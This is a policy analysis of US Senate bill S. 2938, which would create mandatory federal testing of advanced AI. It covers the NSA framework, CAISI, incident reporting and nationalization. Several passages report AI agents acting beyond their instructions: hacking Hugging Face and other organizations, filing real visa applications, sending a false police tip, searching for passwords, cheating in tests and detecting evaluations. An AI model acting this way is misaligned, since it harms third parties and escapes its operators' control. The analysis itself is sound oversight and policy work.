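The order gave the leading role to the NSA, which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The NSA and other agencies had until August 1 to develop classified benchmarks, or standard tests, of models' hacking abilities. They also had to design the voluntary framework, which lets a developer ask whether a forthcoming model is powerful enough to be a "covered frontier model". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that if it is, the developer can give the government up to 30 days of access and help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive the model next. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*.

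The order does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted by the law firm Ropes & Gray. The firm noted that developers might not know in advance whether a model met the classified threshold. S. 2938 is better on this point because companies can read its threshold, though it has many ambiguities.

How the framework has worked is hard to judge because the White House has kept it secret. Officials briefed selected companies on August 4 and did not inform the others, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the public would not learn which companies were covered, what criteria the government used or who the trusted partners were. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*,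 relayed critics' warning that the government might be quietly deciding who got a head start.

Later in August, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said "We want access to all the models" but did not name any company that had provided an unreleased one. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that his remarks did not establish that the program was fully operating. It also reported that the White House had told developers the testing would exclude open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a serious omission because nobody can withdraw such models once they have been downloaded, and S. 2938 has no similar exception.

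In September, more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked the administration to release the framework, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it under FOIA (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covered. There is no good public evidence on how many models the government has tested under the framework or whether the tests changed anything.

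On June 12, while officials were still writing the framework, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, after a 12-day delay. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, and that the framework is "voluntary" in name only.

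The think tank, a frequent critic of the president, is probably right that OpenAI had Anthropic's experience in mind. But export controls are a separate power from the testing framework. The restrictions, which the administration later lifted, temporarily cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, according to Defense One. The episode is better evidence that the government can pressure developers than that it has a working system for testing their models.

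### Whether a second evaluator is wasteful

The Foundation for American Innovation does not oppose federal testing, but it objects that Blackburn's draft would establish CAISI permanently in law and then create a separate evaluator at the Department of Energy without explaining why. The foundation calls CAISI "a far more natural home" because it already has relationships with the developers and the national laboratories and belongs to an agency that writes technical standards. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, also called CAISI the right institutional home for the work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*.

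Duplicate testing would burden developers, who might have to prepare the same model for CAISI, the NSA and the Department of Energy, with different security rules and different engineers on call for each. The agencies would also compete for the few people who are good at this work. CAISI's agreements already allow classified testing, which weakens the case for using the department because its tests would be classified.

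But the foundation was writing in April 2026, before the administration restricted CAISI and gave the NSA the lead on cyber testing. An evaluator with good relationships is less useful to Congress if the White House can tell it to stop publishing. Moving the program to the Department of Energy would not make it independent, because the Secretary of Energy also answers to the president. However, the Secretary would have a legal duty to report to Congress, which a president could not cancel by instructing staff.

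The overlap is also only partial. CAISI and the NSA both test models' hacking skills, so a third set of cyber tests would add the least. The nuclear tests need the department in any case, and none of the three has clearly taken on testing for loss of control. Some repetition is useful too. The Federation of American Scientists criticizes the executive order because the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. It proposes assessors at federally funded research centers, which do not depend on AI developers for money. Most of the national laboratories are such centers, although the federation's examples work mainly for the Pentagon.

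### Whether testing has to be compulsory

The foundation's deeper objection to the bill is that it would make testing mandatory. It considers voluntary testing a "healthy equilibrium" and does not want Congress to reopen the question. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, similarly argues that no new law is needed for laboratories to share important new models with CAISI a few weeks before release. It warns that a choke point created with good intentions would become a political tool for a later administration.

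The events of June partly answer that warning, because the administration found a choke point without a testing law and used it on one company with little public explanation. A statute that applied the same duties to every large developer could be fairer, but S. 2938 would need better protections to achieve that, such as a way to appeal the Secretary's requests.

Voluntary testing also covers only the developers that agree to it. NIST and Axios named five developers with CAISI agreements in May, and Meta was not one of them. Nolan reported that in August Meta became the third major laboratory to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. Meta may have cooperated with the government in other ways. Still, a company can have a dangerous model without having an agreement, and under a voluntary system it can end an agreement whenever it likes.

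Only Congress can reliably close that gap. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have made its framework mandatory without authority from an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. That is a good reason to pass a law requiring testing, but it does not settle which agency should run the tests. Congress could give the same power to CAISI, along with more money and a duty to report its results.

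### Dividing the work

S. 2938 does not mention CAISI or the NSA, which leaves unclear how the department should work with them. It does not specify whether an evaluation by CAISI would count as participation in the program, or whether the department could share a developer's weights with other federal testers. Terms that a company had negotiated with CAISI might not bind the department.

Suppose CAISI finds that a model's safeguards work well, and a month later the department's red team gets past them. The model may have changed between the tests, or the second team may have been more skilled. If the agencies cannot compare their methods, the developer will quote the more favorable result, and Congress will have trouble deciding which one to believe.

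The Secretary could prevent much of this without an amendment. Federal agencies can already pay one another for services, so the department could have CAISI run the standard cyber, biological and chemical tests while its own laboratories handled nuclear risks and built a team to test for loss of control. This would combine the department's legal power to demand materials with CAISI's working relationships with developers. But the Departments of Energy and Commerce would have to agree on money, credit and access to secrets, probably within the same 90 days.

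Congress could avoid that negotiation by assigning the roles itself. The House draft partly does this by requiring the Department of Energy, NIST and the National Science Foundation to set up a shared testbed program. In Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, favored both early access for the intelligence agencies and a role for Commerce. A similar clause in S. 2938 could name a lead agency for each kind of risk and let a developer submit a model once for all the agencies.

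## Reports to developers and Congress, and the plan for permanent oversight

After testing a system, the program would report to the developer, and the Secretary of Energy would separately report to Congress. The U.S. Senate text sets up these exchanges:

| From | To | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Secretary | Materials and information for the tests | On request |
| Program | Participating developer | Formal report on risks and safety measures | No deadline |
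| Program | Not specified | Recommended containment protocols, contingency plans and ways to reduce risks | No deadline |
| Secretary | Congress | Detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight | Within 360 days of enactment |
| Secretary | Congress | Updated recommendation | At least once a year |

Suppose testers found that a coding agent searched for passwords whenever it encountered a locked file. The report to the developer might explain how often this happened and which safeguards stopped it. A containment protocol might recommend running the agent only on machines without stored passwords, and a contingency plan might name the people who could cut off its access. The developer is the obvious recipient of these plans, but companies an escaped agent might attack could also use them.

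Congress would get the Secretary's summary of the results. The department would not have to send it a copy of each developer's report, so a lawmaker who wanted the details on one company's model would have to ask for them. Developers would not have to reply to their reports.

### What the public would see

The bill does not require anyone to publish test results. Senator Hawley's office promised that the program would "ensure real transparency", but it described this transparency as developers submitting information to the department.

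An existing law would make some of the Secretary's recommendation public anyway. Young and Halpern (2023), in *"Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act" Implementation Guidance*, explain that agencies must send most reports required by statute to the Government Publishing Office between 30 and 60 days after submitting them to Congress. The office then has 30 days to post them online, according to the statute's text in PolicyRisk's *Establishment of Online Portal for Congressionally Mandated Reports*. An unclassified recommendation would therefore be public within about three months. The site must also list late and missing reports where practicable, which matters a little because S. 2938 has no penalty for missing the deadline.

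Agencies do not have to publish classified information or anything exempt from disclosure under FOIA, such as trade secrets. Since the program's tests would be classified, the department could withhold most of the findings. The reports to individual developers would also stay private, because they do not go to Congress. Many statutes deal with this by requiring an unclassified report with a classified annex, and S. 2938 would be better with the same requirement.

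### No duty to report incidents

More seriously, the bill would not require developers to tell the government when their systems cause an incident. Senator Hawley faced this problem after the attack on Hugging Face. In September 2026 he opened an investigation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*, and sent OpenAI's chief executive a letter with 16 questions, as LaCasse reported. Under his bill, the Secretary could have demanded answers, but only after learning of the incident.

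Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, argued for incident reporting before the senators introduced the bill. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a brief he wrote with two colleagues, accepts that testing before release is important but argues that the most serious risks often emerge only in real use. Companies hold most of the information about that use. The brief compares this with social media. Social media companies had no systematic duty to monitor or report harms, so policymakers noticed problems such as damage to mental health only once they had become crises.

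Biometric Update applied Ho's argument to S. 2938 and concluded that the yearly updates to Congress would fill only part of the gap. That seems right, because the updates would draw on the program's own data, which would include little about how systems behave after release unless the program requested it.

Other industries offer models for a reporting duty. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) points out that drug manufacturers must report serious side effects and that developers of automated driving systems must submit accident data within a day. A 2022 law gives critical infrastructure companies 72 hours to report major cyber incidents. The paper recommends requiring reports only of severe, narrowly defined events at first and accepting voluntary reports of the rest, because broad criteria can overwhelm an agency with reports of trivial events.

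The bill's definition of an adverse AI incident would be a poor basis for a duty to report incidents, because it covers almost any case in which an AI breaks an instruction. If an agent did 10 million tasks a day and misbehaved in 0.8 percent of them, the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, its developer would have to file 80,000 reports a day.

The administration has since produced a better definition. In October 2026 three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and compromises the limits its operator set. "Significant" would exclude a chatbot that wrote 120 words instead of 100. The practices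 also define near misses and provide channels for reporting them.

A White House task force went further that month and said developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models. The demand seems to rest more on the administration's influence over the companies than on any statute, so a later administration could drop it. House members have proposed legal requirements. A June bill would make developers report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Another bill, which had cleared committee, would require incident reports and outside audits (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

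Two incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October suggest what a reporting duty would have to cover. According to Hoefer, a model that was supposed to fill out a practice form found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic was testing the model that filed the visa applications, so a duty limited to released products, which Ho's brief emphasizes, could have missed that case.

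Anthropic did not detect the false tip until late September, and it told the police in early October. With a 72-hour deadline that started at discovery, the police would have learned of it a few days sooner at most. To avoid the two-month delay, the law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents well enough to notice such incidents.

The Secretary could fill much of the gap without an amendment by sending every developer a standing request to report serious incidents. But developers might write guarded reports because, as Hoefer notes, a candid account of what engineers knew could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Aviation regulators address this problem by shielding pilots from some penalties when they voluntarily report safety problems. Similar protection for developers, which only Congress could provide, would be sensible for near misses but hard to defend for incidents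 that seriously hurt people.

### The six parts of the plan

The recommendation to Congress has six required parts, and the program's tests would provide much better evidence for some than for others.

The plan must first summarize the test results, including what they show about weaponization, self-replication, scheming, autonomous decision-making and automated AI development. The standard tests measure the likelihood of adverse incidents. The ability to self-replicate or do AI research is not itself an incident, so the program would need separate tests for such capabilities. Self-replication is fairly easy to test on a closed network. Testers could give an agent access to its own weights and a second computer, then check whether it got a working copy running there.

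Automated AI development is harder to judge from outside. Testers could set a system research tasks and compare its work with that of human researchers, but a developer's records of how much of its research is already done by AI would be better evidence, and the Secretary could request them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked the administration in June to consider self-improving AI in its voluntary tests, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). S. 2938 would require at least the report to Congress to cover the subject. The findings on scheming would probably be the least reliable, since models can often detect a test.

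For the second part, the Secretary must recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures. Choosing a passing score for a license requires knowing how scores relate to harm. Suppose the department proposed to license only agents that caused incidents in fewer than 0.1 percent of test runs. To check that limit, it would have to compare how agents above and below it behaved after release. The program would produce the test scores, but without incident reports the department would have little to compare them with.

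The third part covers automatic, continuous monitoring of AI hardware, computing resources and cloud services. The bill calls for these proposals to be based on observed relationships between computing and systems' abilities. The program could compare training figures supplied by developers with test scores, but a few dozen systems, all trained with more than 10^26 operations, would not show how much computing it takes for a dangerous ability to first appear. The Secretary would also need usage records from companies that own chips, but a firm that only rents out chips is not a covered developer. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that President Biden's 2023 order had required information about large computing clusters.

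The plan must also explain how the rules would adapt as algorithms become more efficient. The program could measure these gains well for a while by tracking how much computation it takes to train a system to the same score. If a certain score took 10^27 operations in the first year and the amount fell fivefold each year, it would take 2 × 10^26 in the second year and 4 × 10^25 in the third. By then a developer could build an equally capable system below the bill's threshold, and the program would have no right to test it and so could no longer track the trend.

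The fifth part covers money and institutions, including whether permanent oversight needs a new office or agency. The program's own costs, staffing problems and disputes with developers would provide good evidence on this question. But the Secretary would be advising Congress on whether the Secretary's own department should remain in charge of oversight. Congress could ask its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, for a second opinion.

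The final part asks for comprehensive evaluations of the most serious dangers: systems that escape human oversight, approach superintelligence, threaten economic competition and labor markets, undermine civil liberties or endanger humanity's existence. Tests of an AI system cannot measure most of these. To judge the effect on jobs, the department would need figures on employment, wages and AI use by occupation, which other agencies already collect, and developers' data on what customers use their systems for. To judge the effect on civil liberties, it would need to know how police, employers and landlords use AI. An estimate of existential risk would depend on arguments about future systems, although test results could strengthen or weaken some of those arguments.

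Congress would not have to vote on the recommendation or even hold a hearing. In its post, MIRI still valued the recommendation as a way to force the subject onto the agenda, informed by an up-to-date understanding of AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also welcomed the bill in a 2025 statement by MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organizations asked for binding government safety standards and compulsory independent audits, and called such safeguards the minimum they would expect. S. 2938 falls well short of that because it would have the Secretary only recommend standards.

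### What the bill means by superintelligence

The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", all three of these characteristics: it can work autonomously for long periods toward broad objectives, it matches or exceeds human performance in most domains, and it has the potential to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control, posing "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

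The first two criteria are less demanding than the term "superintelligence" suggests. On the first, the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for days without direction, though toward a narrow goal. The second requires only that a system match people at most tasks, whereas researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. The bill does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, which could change when a system meets the second criterion by years.

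Most disputes would probably be about self-modification. The words "potentially" and "plausibly" make that characteristic easy to meet, since many agents can already edit software and might edit their own. But no test can directly measure an unprecedented risk to humanity, so two honest evaluators could see the same results and disagree about whether the system qualified.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar define superintelligence differently in their September 2026 bill to ban it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that their definition covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Because either criterion is enough, the definition could apply to a system with a narrow but catastrophic skill. Their bill would also pause the most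 advanced development and allow prison terms of up to 20 years in some cases. Under S. 2938, meeting the definition of superintelligence would have no automatic legal consequence.

The program would help Congress determine whether "controlled AI systems" could reach superintelligence, escape human oversight or threaten humanity's existence. It would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence "if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise". The bill does not specify who decides that, or how likely or how soon superintelligence has to be. A Secretary of Energy who doubted that superintelligence would arise could wait indefinitely. It would be wiser to prepare the options early, because a department that started only when superintelligence seemed likely might not finish in time.

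### Nationalization as an option

The options would include "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", but the department would only develop and propose them. The bill would not itself authorize nationalization, so Congress would have to pass another law, and the Constitution would require the government to pay the company's owners.

Biometric Update called this perhaps the bill's most controversial clause. The Foundation for American Innovation listed the same study in Senator Blackburn's draft among provisions that it said would irreparably undermine American technological leadership. MIRI's post welcomed the clause as a sign that the sponsors took superintelligence seriously. The Cairo Review interpreted the wording in Blackburn's draft more moderately, as an early sign of contingency planning.

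The strongest arguments against nationalization itself come from *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, by the free-market R Street Institute. The institute argues that officials would pick winners, that companies would compete for political favor instead of customers, and that the country would lose the private investment and experimentation that made it a technological leader. A government that owned AI companies could also influence the information their models gave people. As an example of political interference, the institute cites the administration's use of its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open.

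These are good reasons to be wary of nationalization but weaker objections to a study, which could reach the same conclusion. The study could still do some harm if investors took it as a sign that Congress was preparing to take over their companies. But R Street cites reports that senior administration officials have already discussed taking shares in AI companies or sharing their profits, and the risk from a study seems small by comparison.

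The supporters' case is also incomplete, because public ownership would not make a system safe. A government laboratory could build superintelligence as recklessly as a private one, perhaps with less outside scrutiny. Taking over American companies would not stop a foreign laboratory either. MIRI recognized this problem in its post and wanted the plan to cover how the United States could be confident that other countries were also preventing or managing superintelligence, most likely through international agreements.

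Others favor public ownership for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that publicly owned models could serve democratic values instead of profits. The Secretary would have to distinguish these aims in the study, since an arrangement that spread AI's benefits widely might not slow its development.

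"Other strategic measures" may be the more useful part of the clause. The Cairo Review describes several stages short of a takeover. The government could start by requiring reports and evaluations, then control access to the most dangerous abilities, and later move some development into secure facilities while the companies remained privately owned. The Review describes a formal takeover as plausible only if these measures failed or a crisis struck. A good set of options would specify, for each step, what test result or event justified it, what legal authority it needed and how the government would reverse it.

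### Seven years of yearly reports

If the department used all the time the bill allows, the calendar would look like this:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The bill becomes law |
| 90 | The program opens |
| 360 | First recommendation reaches Congress |
| 725 | First yearly update |
| 2,550 | Sixth yearly update |
| About 2,556 | The program ends unless Congress renews it |

The department would need part of the 270 days before the first recommendation to write the document and clear it for release, but it could gain time by opening the program early.

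If the bill had become law the day it was introduced, the program would have opened by December 28, 2025, and the first recommendation would have been due on September 24, 2026. Between those dates, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The department would have had about ten weeks after the attack to investigate it and revise its recommendation. By early December 2026, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were in use, but the next update would not have been due until September 2027.

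A yearly report is therefore much too slow to warn Congress about a particular model. It is better suited to the plan's less urgent questions, such as how to structure a new agency or whether efficiency gains have made the threshold obsolete. Yearly reporting is only the bill's minimum, and the program could brief lawmakers at any time under its duty to assist Congress. But the bill does not require an urgent warning when a test goes badly. Requiring the program to report the most serious findings to Congress within a few days would do more good than adding a second update each year.

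The reports to developers need a deadline as well. S. 2938 sets none, so a developer could release, replace and retire a model before receiving the report on it. The administration's voluntary framework at least limits the government's early access to 30 days. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, describes a letter in which five Democratic senators criticized that framework as opaque.

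The seven-year limit is easier to defend. Gailmard and colleagues favor expiration dates and periodic reviews for rules on fast-changing technology, because these let the rules adapt without a complete overhaul of the law. Seven years would also give the program time to learn from its early mistakes, although engineers might hesitate to join an office that could close. On the latest permitted schedule, however, the last update would reach Congress about a week before the program expired, after lawmakers would have had to decide whether to renew it.

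## The bill's course through Congress

S. 2938 does not appear to have advanced since its introduction. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on September 29, 2025, and in June 2026 the bill-tracking site Legisletter listed no later action or floor debate. The bill does not seem to have a companion in the House.

The Commerce Committee was a hard place for the bill to start, partly because neither Hawley nor Blumenthal sits on it. A committee's chair largely decides which bills get a markup, the meeting where members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Commerce's chair, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had different priorities and had suggested limiting state regulation of AI even without a federal law to replace it, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026).

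Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on the committee, became a cosponsor on March 19, 2026, according to PolicyRisk. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) said that Blackburn, as a subcommittee chair, might have enough influence to get the bill considered, but warned that the AI industry's opposition could still stop it. In June she was the only one of the committee's 28 members who had cosponsored the bill.

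### Senator Blackburn's version

Senator Blackburn had adopted the bill's testing program in her own broad AI framework before she cosponsored the bill. She previewed the framework in December 2025 without legislative text. The program is Section 9 in her office's summary, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. She released the text on March 18, 2026, the day before she cosponsored S. 2938. It runs to nearly 300 pages and combines her proposals with those of colleagues from both parties, on subjects from children's safety to copyright.

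The initials of the draft's official name, which begins *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate*, help spell out "TRUMP AMERICA AI". Title VI of the draft copies S. 2938 almost word for word:

| S. 2938 | Blackburn's draft | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Section 2: Congress's opinion and the program's purposes | No equivalent in Title VI | Omitted |
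| Section 3: fifteen definitions | Section 601: fourteen definitions | Defines "artificial intelligence" elsewhere |
| Section 4: developers' duties, bar on deployment, daily fine | Section 602 | None of substance |
| Section 5: testing, reports, plan for Congress, seven-year limit | Section 603 | None of substance |
| No effective date | 180 days after enactment, with exceptions | Added |

The change to the definition of AI would have little effect, because Blackburn's draft uses the definition in a 2020 federal law, which is very close to the wording in S. 2938.

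Losing Section 2 matters more, because courts often look to a law's stated purposes when its wording is unclear. Section 2's list of separate concerns is some of the best evidence that damage to civil liberties alone can be an "adverse AI incident", despite the "and" in the definition. Blackburn's draft omits that list but keeps the "and", as well as the puzzling term "interface engine".

The effective date in Senator Blackburn's act is an improvement on S. 2938, under which developers' duties could start before the program existed. According to her office's March summary, the act would take effect 180 days after enactment unless a provision specified otherwise. The most sensible reading is that the Secretary of Energy would have to open the program by day 90 and developers' duties would start on day 180. This would leave less time for compulsory testing, because the first recommendation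 to Congress would still be due on day 360. The department could compel developers to cooperate for only 180 days before then, whereas S. 2938 would allow at least 270 days from the program's opening.

Combining the program with other bills could also make its test results useful in lawsuits. Title VII of Blackburn's draft is the AI LEAD Act, the liability bill that Hawley introduced with Senator Durbin. It would let people sue a developer for failing to warn of a danger, but they would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. A federal report describing that risk would be strong evidence, if the plaintiff could obtain it. S. 2938 creates no such right to sue, so a developer would risk less by ignoring a report.

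The March draft has no title equivalent to Section 4 of the December framework, which would have required large developers to manage catastrophic risks and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. Section 4 also called for a channel for developers and their employees to report critical safety incidents anonymously. These provisions would have partly filled the largest gap in the testing program, which does not require incident reporting.

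Senator Blackburn presented the draft as a way to carry out President Trump's call for a single national rulebook. Her office's announcement, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says the program would evaluate systems and collect data. It does not mention that developers would have to take part and could not deploy their systems otherwise, but the longer summaries include both points.

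The March document is a discussion draft, a text that a lawmaker circulates for comment without introducing it as a bill. It has blanks where the bill number and committee would go. Blackburn does not appear to have introduced it since, and the Senate cannot refer it to a committee or vote on it until she does.

### Who supported and opposed it

Few organizations have taken a public position on S. 2938. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed it in 2025, and MIRI strongly supported it in a post. Both valued the bill as a start but wanted stronger federal oversight than it provides.

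The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) opposed the bill. Its article described a system of "testing and approval", and much of the case against the bill is weaker without the approval requirement. The remaining objection, that the Secretary of Energy could use open-ended requests to delay a release, is a fair criticism of the text. The magazine's main critic of the bill, Dean Ball, worked at the Foundation for American Innovation, so the two best-known opponents are not entirely independent of each other.

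In April 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation published a critique of Blackburn's draft. It objected to the testing program on grounds of security, duplication, cost and the short deadline. Nearly all of these objections also apply to S. 2938, because Blackburn copied the program's text from it. But Blackburn's draft is a much larger bill, which the foundation called "the most sweeping federal AI legislation proposed to date". One of the foundation's leading examples of harm was a clause declaring that training AI on copyrighted work is never "fair use", the legal doctrine that permits some copying without permission. S. 2938 has no such clause.

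Praise for the draft is likewise not evidence of support for compulsory testing. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, quotes Mike Davis of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, who liked having one national framework in place of 50 state ones. The Authors Guild also welcomed the draft. Putting the program in a large bill gave it more allies, but they supported the bill for other provisions and might not have fought to keep the program.

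### The incidents of summer 2026

A series of AI hacking incidents revived interest in S. 2938. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic announced that its test models had hacked other organizations. On August 10, a letter published by Representative Casar's office (2026) urged House Speaker Mike Johnson to immediately schedule open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies.

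Blumenthal used the Hugging Face attack to argue for the bill. In a September letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he cited researchers who had found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had made nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. He also cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had given its outside investigators data on only one week of the operation. He concluded that the episode showed the need for "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing and oversight" of the kind his bill would require, according to his office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*.

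That overstates what the bill would do. It calls for independent assessments only "to the extent feasible", and they would examine AI systems, while Blumenthal was complaining about an investigation of an incident. A better argument would have been that the Secretary could have demanded records from the other weeks.

A researcher resigning from Anthropic then warned that AI's own developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", Gold (2026) reported on September 10 in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. Several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with fears about their own products. These statements are good evidence of what some insiders believed, but they added little evidence about how likely a catastrophe was. They got Congress's attention in a way that the bill's introduction had not.

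### The letter asking for a vote

Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders in a mid-September letter for a vote on S. 2938. According to Solender's September 15 report, they claimed that recent attacks by swarms of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger to the country's computer systems. They warned that Congress could not delay legislation on advanced AI much longer.

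Hawley described the bill more modestly to reporters. He said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally, and he wanted to "put a little more process around it" so that it would continue (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). This was probably a shrewd approach to Republicans who did not want to defy the president, but it undersold the bill, which would make testing compulsory, extend it to AI systems that deceive their operators, and have the Department of Energy study nationalization.

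The timing was poor because the House was about to leave for a six-week recess that would last until after the November election, and Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before leaving.

Johnson and Trump also opposed new AI regulation in general, though neither was commenting on S. 2938. Johnson said that the companies could "self-police" and that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He particularly objected to a moratorium on development because he thought the United States would lose its lead over China. S. 2938 would not impose a moratorium, so that objection hardly applies to it. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had tremendous power over the companies. That objection is more relevant to the bill, and the export controls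 his administration had placed on Anthropic's models in June gave it some support.

Senate leaders were focused on another AI bill, not yet released, that Majority Leader John Thune was working on with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Gold's sources considered it the only bill with a chance before 2027, but it stalled too. On September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

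This left S. 2938 with very little chance of a committee vote in the fall. If the chair could not get agreement on a bill he was helping to write, he had little reason to take up one he had not cosponsored.

### The September 30 hearing

On September 30, a subcommittee of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, chaired by Hawley, held a hearing on the national security risks of AI agents that hack other systems. The hearing could publicize S. 2938 but could not advance it, because the bill had been referred to a different committee.

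Blumenthal urged support for S. 2938. Hawley focused on a new bill he was planning, which would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. According to Roll Call, he compared AI agents to any other product and said the maker should pay when one causes serious harm.

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, made the proposal closest to compulsory testing. He wanted compulsory embedded evaluation during development and internal use, and he wanted companies to preserve their agents' "chain of thought", the written reasoning a model produces as it works. Investigators use it to find out why an agent did something, as METR and Redwood did after the Hugging Face attack. S. 2938 would let the Secretary request such records but would not require developers to keep them. A company that deleted its logs every week could truthfully reply that it had nothing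 to send. A short rule on how long developers must keep records would make the bill's power to request information much more useful.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested relying more on the courts. He argued that existing consumer protection and injury law could hold AI companies accountable, and encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, under which an injured person does not have to prove that the developer was careless. Ohm also noted that criminal hacking laws can require proof of intent, which is hard to apply when software does the hacking.

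Strict liability would give companies a reason to test their own systems without the government running any tests. But it applies only after someone has been hurt and can afford to sue, and no company could pay for the damage from a large enough disaster. Congress would also learn nothing from it about models that had not yet caused harm. One attraction of Blackburn's draft is that it combines liability with federal testing, which would work better together than either would alone.

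The other Republicans on the subcommittee gave Hawley little help. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China, while Ashley Moody of Florida asked about options for reporting incidents. Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards and reviews. The day before, at the White House, AI executives had signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". These gave Republicans who were reluctant to regulate an easy alternative to voting for a law.

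### New bills after the election

By early December the debate had moved toward stronger measures, but S. 2938 was mostly left out of it. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) identified three serious proposals on advanced AI, all of which would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill was not one of them.

| Proposal | Who would test | Power over a release |
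|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | None over a developer that complies |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary could block it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Developer would need approval first |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Government could block dangerous models |

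The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before companies released them or used them internally, and CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities. As Hashim and colleagues point out, its main weakness is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. On paper, S. 2938 would start much sooner. The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three Commerce proposals with sponsors from both parties, an advantage S. 2938 has had from the beginning.

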